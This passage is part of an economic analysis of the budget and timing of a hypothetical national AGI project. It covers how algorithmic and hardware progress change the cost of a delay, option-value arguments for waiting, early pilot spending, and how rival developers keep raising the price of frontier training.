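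Each of the other treatments suits a particular purpose. A ministry of industry that wants to know how many chips and power stations the country could mobilise does not need an algorithmic term, and a government that wants parity with American companies has good reason to look at what they are buying. A treasury would be mistaken, however, to treat any of these totals as the price of AGI. Leicht's $500 billion, for instance, would pay for roughly four years of competing at the frontier. The project would need more money to stay there after that, and Leicht expected subsidies to continue until it could support itself from sales.

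These totals are also of little use to a treasury deciding when to spend. If the government in Berg and Ho's calculation bought everything a year later, the result would include only the hardware gain, 1.3 times as many FLOP for the same money. In the competitor-based estimates, a year's delay would probably raise the cost, because the companies being matched would have built more by then.

### What governments have funded

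Actual public programmes have been much smaller than any of these proposals. The largest recent American example is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. That is about 2% of one year's spending in Berg and Ho's scenario.

The Genesis Mission also differs in purpose, since it uses AI to speed up scientific research, while an AGI project would concentrate its money on building one very capable system. Spread evenly across 278 awards, $5 billion would come to about $18 million each, less than Epoch AI's figure of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023. The department has compared AI to the Manhattan Project, but these separate awards have little in common with a single consolidated effort.

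European spending has followed a similar pattern. When Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024, the European Commission had announced €800 million over three years for AI computing through EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, about a fortieth of what they were asking for. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers then held some 32,000 AI chips, most of an older generation, and none of the machines was suited to training frontier models. Two years later, Leicht complained that the Commission had repeatedly scaled down ambitious ideas, including its plan for AI "gigafactories".

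When researchers in a programme like the Genesis Mission buy access to finished models, the agency does not need to forecast training compute and can adjust each round of awards to that year's prices.

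## How far the budget moves when the assumed rate changes

An agency that buys finished models can adjust to each year's prices, but a government that plans to train its own model has to guess future prices. To see how much the budget depends on that guess, we can assume a project needs 1.2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with today's algorithms, which is the compute Berg and Ho expected an Apollo-sized budget to buy. That is about 240 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and nobody knows whether AGI would take more or less.

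Berg and Ho's assumptions about chips, overheads and a 100-day run imply roughly 1.2×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar of total budget. A government that bought everything at once would pay about $973 billion using the unrounded figures, or $1 trillion using the rounded ones. Both estimates treat Berg and Ho's 2025 prices as current.

### Four rates and four delays

Now suppose the government postpones the whole project, purchases included, by *n* years. With Berg and Ho's hardware gain of 1.3 a year, the bill becomes:

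**cost = $973 billion ÷ 1.3<sup>n</sup> ÷ (yearly algorithmic factor)<sup>n</sup>**

| Delay | No algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $973 billion | $973 billion | $973 billion | $973 billion |
| One year | $748 billion | $499 billion | $249 billion | $125 billion |
| Two years | $576 billion | $256 billion | $64 billion | $16 billion |
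| Three years | $443 billion | $131 billion | $16 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Four years | $341 billion | $67 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.3 billion |

The threefold and sixfold columns use the central estimates for language models discussed earlier. The 1.5-fold column is close to Patel and Han's rate, and Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) also supports it. Contestants in the speedrun race to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips, using the same training text. Progress since 2019 came to about 1.6-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. Contestants may have tuned their methods to the contest, and a model this small misses any gains that appear only at scale.

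An error in the assumed rate compounds with each year of delay. After one year, the bill at 1.5-fold annual progress is four times the bill at sixfold. After two years it is 16 times as large, and after four years 256 times. The gap in dollars shrinks, from $374 billion after one year to $67 billion after four, because the bill falls at either rate. But a treasury that budgeted for the wrong rate could still fall far short. If it planned a four-year delay at threefold progress and got 1.5-fold, it would have $4.2 billion for a $67 billion bill.

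*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. If it improves 1.5-fold a year, the model would need about 4,400.

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner of the table is doubtful. It implies that after four years of sixfold annual gains, a run that would take 240 times Grok 4's estimated compute today would need only about 9×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's. Algorithms might improve that much, but none of the published rates is based on a comparison anywhere near the scale of this project.

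The table omits Scher's 60-fold catch-up rate because this project has no other developer to catch up with. That rate would cut the bill after two years to $160 million.

### The date of purchase and the date of training

So far we have assumed that the government buys its chips and trains its model in the same year, but it could buy first and train later. A chip bought today can run a method invented next year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that better algorithms make an existing fleet of hardware comparable to a larger one. A government that buys early but waits to train therefore gives up only the improvement in hardware.

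Suppose a project spends the same amount in each of three years and trains in the third. As in Berg and Ho's calculation, the three purchases add up to 3.99 times the compute that the first year's money buys. If the project instead holds all the money until the third year, when each dollar buys 1.69 times as much compute as in the first, the total is 3 × 1.69, or 5.07 times, a gain of 27%. The training run uses the third year's algorithms either way, so the same algorithmic factor multiplies both totals.

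The next table applies this to the $973 billion project.

| Chips bought | Run starts | No algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Today | $973 billion | $973 billion | $973 billion | $973 billion |
| Today | In two years | $973 billion | $432 billion | $108 billion | $27 billion |
| Equal sums today, in one year and in two | In two years | $732 billion | $325 billion | $81 billion | $20 billion |
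| In two years | In two years | $576 billion | $256 billion | $64 billion | $16 billion |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a two-year delay saves $909 billion. Delaying the run saves $865 billion of that, and delaying the purchase saves only $44 billion. These figures don't include the value of having the capability sooner.

Buying early has another drawback, because the government must choose the number of chips before it knows how much algorithms will have improved. Spending $108 billion today buys the right number only if progress is threefold. If the rate were 1.5-fold, the chips would supply a quarter of the compute needed, and making up the rest in the third year would cost another $192 billion. If it were sixfold, the run would not need three-quarters of the chips.

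The hardware gain depends on which chips a buyer can get. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave only 1.2 times as much performance per constant dollar as one bought at the end of 2023, while Nvidia's newer GB300 gave 2.8 times as much. The formula's annual factor of 1.3 implies a gain of 1.69 times over two years, so a government that gets new chips late could gain much less by waiting than the table suggests.

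Waiting may save less than usual over the next few years. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that AI data centres are taking memory, an essential component of AI chips, as fast as manufacturers can make it. The chief executive of Micron, one of the three companies that dominate the market, expected supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. If price-performance did not improve for two years, the figures in the last row of the table would rise to match those in the second, and the project would cost $108 billion at threefold whether the government bought now or later.

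Owners of older chips have also lost less than the trend implies. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026 and H200 rents 160%. A government that had bought those chips early could have rented them out for more than it expected. But a few months of scarcity are weak evidence that chips will hold their value for several years.

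### Which uncertainty dominates

Some errors grow with the delay, while others stay the same size. The table below shows how far apart the lowest and highest project costs would be if one input varied and the others stayed fixed.

| Input | Range | Spread after two years | Spread after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold to 6-fold a year | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| Hardware price-performance | No gain to 1.66-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 7.6-fold |
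| Compute requirement | A tenth to ten times the assumed figure | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| Chip used for the starting price | H100 or GB300 | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Length of the run | 100 or 200 days | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The hardware range runs from no gain at all, a pessimistic assumption, to the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Even across that range, hardware affects the budget much less than algorithms do.

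Whether the rate of algorithmic progress or the compute requirement adds more uncertainty to the budget depends on the goal. If the requirement could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, it is the larger source of uncertainty until the delay exceeds about 3.3 years. A tenfold error is optimistic for AGI, since Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Uncertainty in the rate would take almost 12 years to produce a spread that wide. If the goal is to match an existing model whose training compute is known to within a factor of five, the rate becomes the larger uncertainty after about 2.3 years.

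The requirement matters much less to the choice of date. Raising it tenfold multiplies the cost by ten whatever the delay, so the proportion saved by waiting stays the same. A one-year delay saves 23% with hardware gains alone, 49% if algorithms also improve 1.5-fold, 74% at threefold and 87% at sixfold. A treasury should therefore worry most about the requirement when estimating the cost of AGI, and about the rate when estimating the savings from a delay.

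### Rates that change during the delay

A constant rate is convenient, but the cost depends on the total gain between now and the run, and progress may slow down or speed up on the way. In the long run, the model by Whitfill and colleagues, which ties progress to compute, reduces to one equation:

**growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute**

Here λ measures how strongly research responds to extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because the growth rates are logarithmic, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the yearly algorithmic factor to its square root. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that factor at about 3.5, so it would fall to about 1.9.

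A slowdown of that size is plausible. According to Epoch AI, the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold is down from about sixfold in 2023, which is about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. However, many of those chips run finished models, so growth in experiment compute may not have slowed as much.

The equation also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, a slowdown in compute had a smaller effect as long as the research workforce kept growing quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT launched.

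For the $973 billion project, four years of threefold annual efficiency gains reduce the cost to $4.2 billion. If the rate falls to its square root, about 1.7-fold, after two years, the cost is $12.6 billion. If it instead doubles to sixfold after two years, the cost is about $1 billion. The slowdown adds $8.4 billion to the cost, more than the $3.2 billion that the speed-up saves.

Automation could speed up algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems might take over relatively early. But a treasury would struggle to recognise the speed-up as it happened. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations and found that the growth rate of frontier capability had nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulated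 data with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps, as it did with the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that the steady past trend might reflect steady growth in compute more than a steady supply of ideas. A government that waited four years might get another advance as large as the Transformer, or only a series of small improvements. An average rate hides that risk because it spreads rare jumps evenly over time.

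### Putting a range in the budget

A budget that quotes one rate leaves out most of this variation. The threefold estimate, for instance, originally came with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the compute requirement to halve, which corresponds to a yearly saving between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. After a two-year delay, the $973 billion project would cost $14 billion at the fastest rate in that interval and $180 billion at the slowest. The later recalculation of that study widened the interval further. The 80% range in the Epoch AI essay, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, gives costs of $144 billion and $230 million after the same delay.

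A finance ministry cannot appropriate a range that wide, but it can publish the estimated cost at slow, central and fast rates of algorithmic progress for each possible start date, and state which year's algorithms the compute requirement assumes. Scharre's CNAS report similarly shows its projection of training compute as a band with a 95% interval.

If the ministry thinks rates of 1.5-fold, threefold and sixfold are equally likely, its expected cost is well above the central case. After two years the three bills are $256 billion, $64 billion and $16 billion, and their average is $112 billion, 75% above the central figure. After four years the average is about $24 billion, nearly six times the central $4.2 billion. Slow progress adds far more to the bill than fast progress removes, so a treasury that always budgets at the central rate will, on average, run short.

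One remedy is to appropriate the central $64 billion and hold a reserve of up to $192 billion, so that the total covers the slow case. The ministry would release the reserve only if progress fell behind, and could revise its size every year. If algorithms improved threefold in the first year, the cost range for a run a year later would narrow from $16–256 billion to $32–128 billion. Developers' secrecy about training compute would make each revision less certain.

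## The argument for waiting

If algorithms improve threefold a year, delaying the $973 billion project by two years cuts its cost by $909 billion. The general argument for waiting assumes that the government wants a fixed capability, that the cost of that capability falls quickly, that the government cannot recover money it has already spent, and that the country loses little by getting the capability a few years later.

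The strength of the argument depends on how fast the cost falls and how much the country loses by waiting. The simplest version leaves out money and is only about when the work would finish.

### When a later start finishes sooner

The astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out a version of this argument for long computer simulations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take 40 months on a computer bought today would then take about 15 months on one bought 25 months from now, so a researcher who waited for the new machine would finish at about the same time as one who started today.

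Suppose that a job would take N years with today's chips and methods, and that speed improves at a continuous rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. (A factor of 3.9 a year gives a g of 1.36.) If the government waits s years before it starts, then:

**finishing time = s + N × e<sup>−gs</sup>**

Let N be the number of years a job would take if it started today, and g the continuous annual growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Delaying the start by a day shortens the run by about g × N days. A delay therefore brings the finish forward only if g × N is greater than 1, that is, if the job would take longer than 1/g years when started today. Such a job finishes earliest with a wait of ln(g × N) ÷ g years, and the run then takes 1/g years.

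At the astronomers' rate, 1/g is 26 months. Someone with a 41-month job finishes soonest by waiting a year to start, which saves about three months. *Simulations* (2012) applies the same formula to scientific computing and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

If only chips improve, by a factor of 1.3 a year, 1/g is nearly four years. Adding threefold annual algorithmic progress raises the combined improvement to 3.9-fold a year and cuts 1/g to about nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which would put 1/g between about six months and just over a year.

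*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same limit by holding the budget and deadline constant and finding the start date that yields the most computation. Starting later gives a developer better chips but less time to use them. The best run again lasts 1/g years, which is 3.6 years with hardware gains alone and 1.2 years with Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress included. Epoch AI later updated the inputs to threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold a year for chips, and got 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

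The model is less convincing as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. A government that buys its chips can still use the limit as advice. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that a developer who rents chips has good reason to wait until close to the deadline and then train briefly on a much larger number.

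The computational argument for waiting fails for the $973 billion project. That sum buys enough chips to finish in 100 days, well under nine months, so a government that wants AGI as early as possible should start at once. With $100 billion, the same run would take about 32 months if it began today, but waiting 11 months and then training for nine would finish it a year earlier. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if the budget is below about $360 billion.

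### When a later start is worth the money

A government that could finish soonest by starting now may still prefer to wait for a lower bill. Suppose that AGI would bring the country a benefit of v dollars a year, that the government discounts the future at a rate r, and that the cost K falls at the continuous rate g. Each year of delay loses v. It also saves interest of about r × K and a price cut that begins at a rate of g × K a year. The government should wait until the two sides balance:

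**start when K has fallen to v ÷ (r + g)**

For the $973 billion project, with r at 5% and a combined improvement of 3.9-fold a year, r + g is 1.41. Starting immediately makes sense only if AGI would bring in at least about $1.4 trillion a year, roughly 4.5% of US GDP.

The usual cost-benefit test is much easier to pass. A project passes if the present value of its benefits exceeds its cost, and at a 5% discount rate a permanent benefit of $49 billion a year would be enough. But this test compares building now only with never building, and a treasury could also build next year at about a quarter of the price.

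The next table shows how both results change with the rate. The last column assumes that AGI would be worth $100 billion a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Waiting finishes sooner if the run would take longer than | Annual benefit needed to start now | Best wait at $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (chips only) | 3.8 years | $304 billion | 4.2 years |
| 1.95-fold (algorithms 1.5-fold) | 18 months | $698 billion | 2.9 years |
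| 3.9-fold (algorithms 3-fold) | 9 months | $1.4 trillion | 1.9 years |
| 7.8-fold (algorithms 6-fold) | 6 months | $2.0 trillion | 1.5 years |

Faster progress makes it harder to justify starting today, but it also shortens the wait, because the price reaches an acceptable level sooner. In the 3.9-fold case, a government that expects a benefit of $100 billion a year would start after 1.9 years and pay $71 billion. Its net gain would be $1.75 trillion in today's money, compared with $1.03 trillion if it started immediately. Even with this fairly modest benefit, the best wait under the formula is well short of a decade.

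The premise that little is lost by waiting is the hardest to defend. The country loses only the benefits it would have had during the delay, since it receives the later benefits either way. But Cotra defined transformative AI as causing a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, and such a system could well be worth more than 4.5% of GDP a year. Someone who argues for waiting therefore has to believe that the benefits in the first few years would be modest, or that the country could get most of them by paying for access to another developer's model. In the second case, v is only the extra value of owning a model.

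The run could also fail. If a treasury gives a run of this size an even chance of producing AGI, the annual benefit needed to justify starting now doubles to $2.7 trillion.

Weakening the other premises generally makes an early start easier to justify:

- **The goal is a fixed capability.** If the government wants to match the frontier instead, the cost rises more than threefold a year. The rate g is then negative, and waiting makes the project more expensive.
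- **The cost falls quickly.** Better algorithms and chips may leave parts of the bill untouched. If only a quarter of the $973 billion fell 3.9-fold a year and the rest stayed constant, the benefit needed to start now would be about $380 billion.
- **The money is unrecoverable.** Chips keep some value after the run. If the government could sell them for half of what it paid, the benefit needed would fall to about $820 billion. That may be too generous, because so large a sale would depress the price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that computers resell for well below their purchase cost even when new.

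### What uncertainty adds

So far we have assumed that the government knows exactly how fast the cost will fall. In practice it would be guessing, and economists have a separate argument for delay under uncertainty. The government cannot undo an investment, so by waiting it keeps the choice of whether to invest. Economists call the value of keeping that choice the option value of waiting.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, illustrate the argument for waiting with a government that plans a canal through the Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but if the government waits, it can still build next year. They conclude that it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, even when the costs include the lost recreation.

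Pindyck shows where the margin comes from, using a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100, so building now yields a profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises, which gives it an even chance of an $850 profit, worth $386 today. Waiting is worth $86 more, although the firm gives up a year's sales. Building at once would be better only if the factory cost less than $642.

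In McDonald and Siegel's model, benefits and costs drift and fluctuate continuously. With a discount rate of 2%, no trend, and a variance of 2% a year in the value of the benefits, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the published version, from 1986, McDonald and Siegel report the same threshold for parameter values they call reasonable.

Their formula also covers a cost that falls over time. Applied to the AGI project, with a steady expected benefit, it gives:

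**annual benefit needed to start now = (r + g + ½εσ²) × K**

Here σ measures how widely the ratio of benefits to costs fluctuates in a year, and ε is a number slightly above 1 that comes out of the calculation. With no fluctuation, this reduces to the earlier rule. If σ is 50%, two and a half times McDonald and Siegel's figure for the stock market, the benefit needed to start the $973 billion project today rises by about 9%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. If only chips improved, the same uncertainty would raise the required benefit by 45%, from $304 billion to about $440 billion.

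Uncertainty therefore adds less to the case for waiting than the option literature might suggest. When the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, the expected fall provides most of the reason to wait, and a government could defend the delay on that basis alone.

Another of McDonald and Siegel's results favours an early start. They show that the risk of losing an investment opportunity while waiting has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Suppose the government has a 20% chance each year of losing its opportunity to build, perhaps because a supplier country bans chip exports. The benefit needed to start today then falls from $1.4 trillion to about $310 billion. A risk of that kind affects the decision far more than ordinary fluctuations in cost.

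### What a government would learn

The publisher's summary of Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard textbook on the subject, describes the option value of waiting for "better (but never complete) information". A treasury that postponed the project until it was sure of the cost would never begin, so it has to ask what it would learn by delaying.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One is about input prices, which change whether or not the investor acts. Suppose a project with a guaranteed payoff of $3.20 costs $3 now and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal probability. Investing now yields $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, yields an expected $0.60.

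Technical uncertainty concerns how much work the project will take, and an investor can resolve it only by doing the work. In Pindyck's example, the completed project is worth $2.80. A first phase costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The expected cost is $3, more than the project is worth, so it fails the ordinary test. But the investor can stop if the second phase is needed, which makes the expected profit −$1 + ½ × $2.80, or $0.40. Waiting would not reveal whether the second phase is needed, so the investor should begin.

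An AGI project has both kinds of uncertainty. A government that waits a year can see how far algorithms and chips have improved and narrow its budget range without spending anything. The compute requirement looks more like technical uncertainty, since nobody will know how large a training run AGI needs until someone completes one. But if private developers train ever larger models, the government can watch whether each increase in compute brings the expected gain in capability. This weakens the technical argument for starting early, although developers' secrecy limits what an outsider can learn.

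A government cannot learn by watching others whether its own agency can hire the staff and keep thousands of chips working together. The agency has to try, which is a reason to spend a little early, even if the main training run can wait.

### Small early spending

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this compromise for a firm deciding whether to adopt AI. The firm can deploy a system now, wait a period, or pay for a pilot and decide later. If it deploys, it earns money immediately but captures only part of any later improvement in AI. If it waits, it can see the improvement first but learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot brings in no revenue, but it makes the firm better at using later AI systems.

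The rule for a pilot is simple:

**run a pilot instead of waiting if its cost is less than the expected increase in the value of the later decision**

A pilot is better than waiting only if the firm learns enough from it to cover the cost. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot, because it makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable.

In Tewari's numerical example, deployment costs 2 units and a pilot costs 0.12. AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good, and a system deployed today would capture 20% of the improvement. The pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. These figures imply that the pilot would be worth more than waiting at any cost below 0.223, or about 11% of the cost of full deployment. If the deployed system could capture 80% of the improvement, immediate deployment would be the best choice, with a value of 0.358.

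Tewari also describes an "AI waiting paradox", in which faster expected progress makes AI more valuable but can make waiting more attractive than deploying immediately. This happens when an early system would capture little of the progress. For example, a training run started today produces a model built with today's methods. Chips bought today can still benefit from later progress because they can run next year's algorithms.

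Tewari presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. They also favour the pilot, which is assumed to make the firm 50% more capable. A government might learn much less from small training runs, because some methods that work in small runs fail in large ones. According to the paper's disclosure, Tewari is affiliated with an investment firm focused on AI and may hold investments whose value the subject could affect.

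For a government, the model's most important omission is rivals. Tewari lists the absence of strategic competition as a limitation and accounts for competition only by subtracting a fixed cost from the value of waiting. This makes the firm deploy earlier, but the size of the cost is an assumption, and the model has no rivals that respond to what the firm does.

### Who pays for the falling cost

The most serious objection to waiting is that somebody has to produce the savings. Algorithms improve because developers pay researchers and run experiments, so if every government and company waited for lower costs, costs would stop falling.

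Evidence on scale strengthens the objection. Gundlach and colleagues argue that when the gain from a new method grows with the size of the training run, efficiency gains require continued investment in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, however good the algorithms became, capability would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing.

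Another explanation in the same paper is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that save compute in small runs, and costs could have kept falling. No experiment has tested this, because compute has not stopped growing.

If everyone waited and algorithmic progress stopped, the threshold formula implies that the benefit needed to start the $973 billion project would fall from $1.4 trillion to $304 billion a year. If chips also stopped improving for lack of buyers, it would fall to $49 billion. Some government or company would then probably find it worthwhile to begin. Universal waiting is therefore unlikely to last, and the argument for waiting works only for those who can rely on others to spend.

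A single government can often treat the rate of progress as independent of its own spending. Private developers were already training large models for their own reasons, and the measured rates of progress come from a world without a national AGI project, so a government that stays out leaves those rates roughly unchanged. But a government whose project would be large enough to speed up research gives up that extra progress by waiting, which the formula does not count.

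A government that relies on others' spending also needs access to what they discover. Published methods are free, but secret ones may be expensive, as Leicht's $93 billion allowance for staff, companies and foreign AI agents suggests. If a latecomer has to pay a similar amount, part of its cost does not fall with time. If it cannot acquire the methods at all, its g may be close to the 1.3-fold rate for chips, even while the leaders' costs fall much faster.

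## The argument that rivals keep the frontier moving

If a government waits for others to make AGI cheaper, those others can use the cheaper methods too. The argument against waiting rests on the assumptions that efficiency gains reach every developer, that rivals spend the savings on larger training runs, and that the value of AGI depends on who gets it first. If all three are true, waiting two years will greatly reduce both what the government pays for AGI and what AGI is worth to it.

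### What cheaper training does for large and small spenders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer can get more performance from the same budget.

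*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, January 2025) illustrates both effects with made-up numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The table extends the pattern to later years, when training is more efficient.

| Budget | Tasks solved today | After a 10-fold efficiency gain | After a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
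| $1 million | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| $10 million | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| $100 million | 60% | 80% | 100% |

After the first tenfold gain, the $10 million developer can do what only the $100 million developer could do before. But the larger developer has by then reached 80%, so the gap is still 20 points. If algorithms and chips together improve 3.9-fold a year, as in the earlier calculations, a tenfold gain takes 1.7 years. The smaller developer therefore stays 1.7 years behind as long as both budgets are constant.

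The gap closes only when the leader can no longer improve. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. In the table, the largest developer reaches its ceiling after a 100-fold gain, and the others then catch up. Waiting makes sense for a capability with a low ceiling, but AGI covers so many tasks that nobody knows where its ceiling is.

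Two of the simplifications in this picture make the smaller developer's position look better than it is. Leading developers increase their budgets. If the largest budget in the table grew 3.8-fold a year while the others stayed the same, the gap would widen by about 12 points a year. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

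### Why companies spend the savings

Amodei wrote the essay after DeepSeek released a model it said had cost about $6 million to train, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Many people concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Amodei replied that the model was roughly on trend. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a model that matched year-old American ones should cost three to four times less. DeepSeek's was somewhat weaker than those, so a cost eight times lower would be unremarkable. He argued that companies put such gains into smarter models and spend more than before, because a more capable model is worth so much.

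Efficiency gains raise spending only if later improvements are worth more to a developer than earlier ones, or if there is a separate reward for beating a rival. If every tenfold increase in effective compute were worth the same amount of money, a better algorithm would give the developer a more capable model at no extra cost. But the value of the next dollar of compute would stay the same, so the developer would not change its budget.

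Amodei also had an interest in the conclusion, because he heads a competitor of DeepSeek and supports tighter export controls on chips. But Anthropic's later accounts support it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the company's compute spending rose 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Of the 2026 total, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. Training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least $5.9 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier.

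Anthropic became more efficient over the same period. It said its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this pattern across the industry as a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. But Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in that year, so its spending might have grown almost as fast without any rivals. The accounts show that savings do not shrink budgets, but not how much of the growth comes from racing.

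### How fast the price of the frontier rises

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Current inputs give a higher rate:

**yearly growth in frontier cost = growth in training compute ÷ growth in FLOP per dollar = 5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.8**

With the faster hardware gains of recent years, the leader's spending grows 3.4-fold a year, as calculated earlier, and algorithmic gains again cancel out. If it grows 3.8-fold a year, a government that matched the leader's spending in one year and then kept its budget flat would spend 26% as much as the leader a year later and 7% as much after two years.

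Company budgets have grown at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a training run.

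A fixed public budget can quickly fall behind private spending. In 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues proposed a three-year budget for a European laboratory worth $35–40 billion at $1.15 to the euro, which is at least 80 times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much per year. The comparison is slightly unfair to the European plan, which would have bought its chips, while much of Anthropic's money goes on rented capacity.

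Rivals have already signed contracts for much of the next few years' growth in computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. The total is close to the $973 billion price of the illustrative national project, although Anthropic will pay it over several years. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it is relying on future revenue and borrowing to pay the rest.

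Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to Anthropic's data centres, and investors arranged much of it before the company's revenue jumped in 2026.

However, growth of 3.8-fold a year cannot last long. The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which means spending grows only about 1.9-fold if hardware keeps improving at the same rate. A developer whose bill grows 3.8-fold therefore doubles its share of total spending every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Starting from Anthropic's $40 billion, or about 4%, such a developer would need all AI capital spending in less than five years. A treasury planning a run two years away should assume that the frontier will be much more expensive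 by then, but one planning ten years ahead should not extend the trend.

### When the threat of a rival brings spending forward

Economists call it preemption when someone invests earlier than cost alone would justify, because a rival might invest first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out the theory in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), which models firms that can adopt a new technology at any time while its price falls.

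Suppose two governments can each build the $973 billion project, and whichever builds first takes the whole $2 trillion prize. Alone, either would wait 1.9 years. But if one plans to build then, the other can take the prize by building a week earlier, and the first can respond by moving a week before that. The undercutting stops only at the date when the project costs as much as the prize is worth. With costs falling 3.9-fold a year, that date was about six months ago, so both governments should already have begun, and the winner would have made nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole proved more generally that, with two firms, the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower.

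They also found that rivals may both prefer to delay if going first brings only a small gain. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion a year to each government once both have it. While only one has it, that government gains an extra $100 billion a year and the other loses $100 billion a year. If both wait 1.9 years, each ends up with a net $1.75 trillion.

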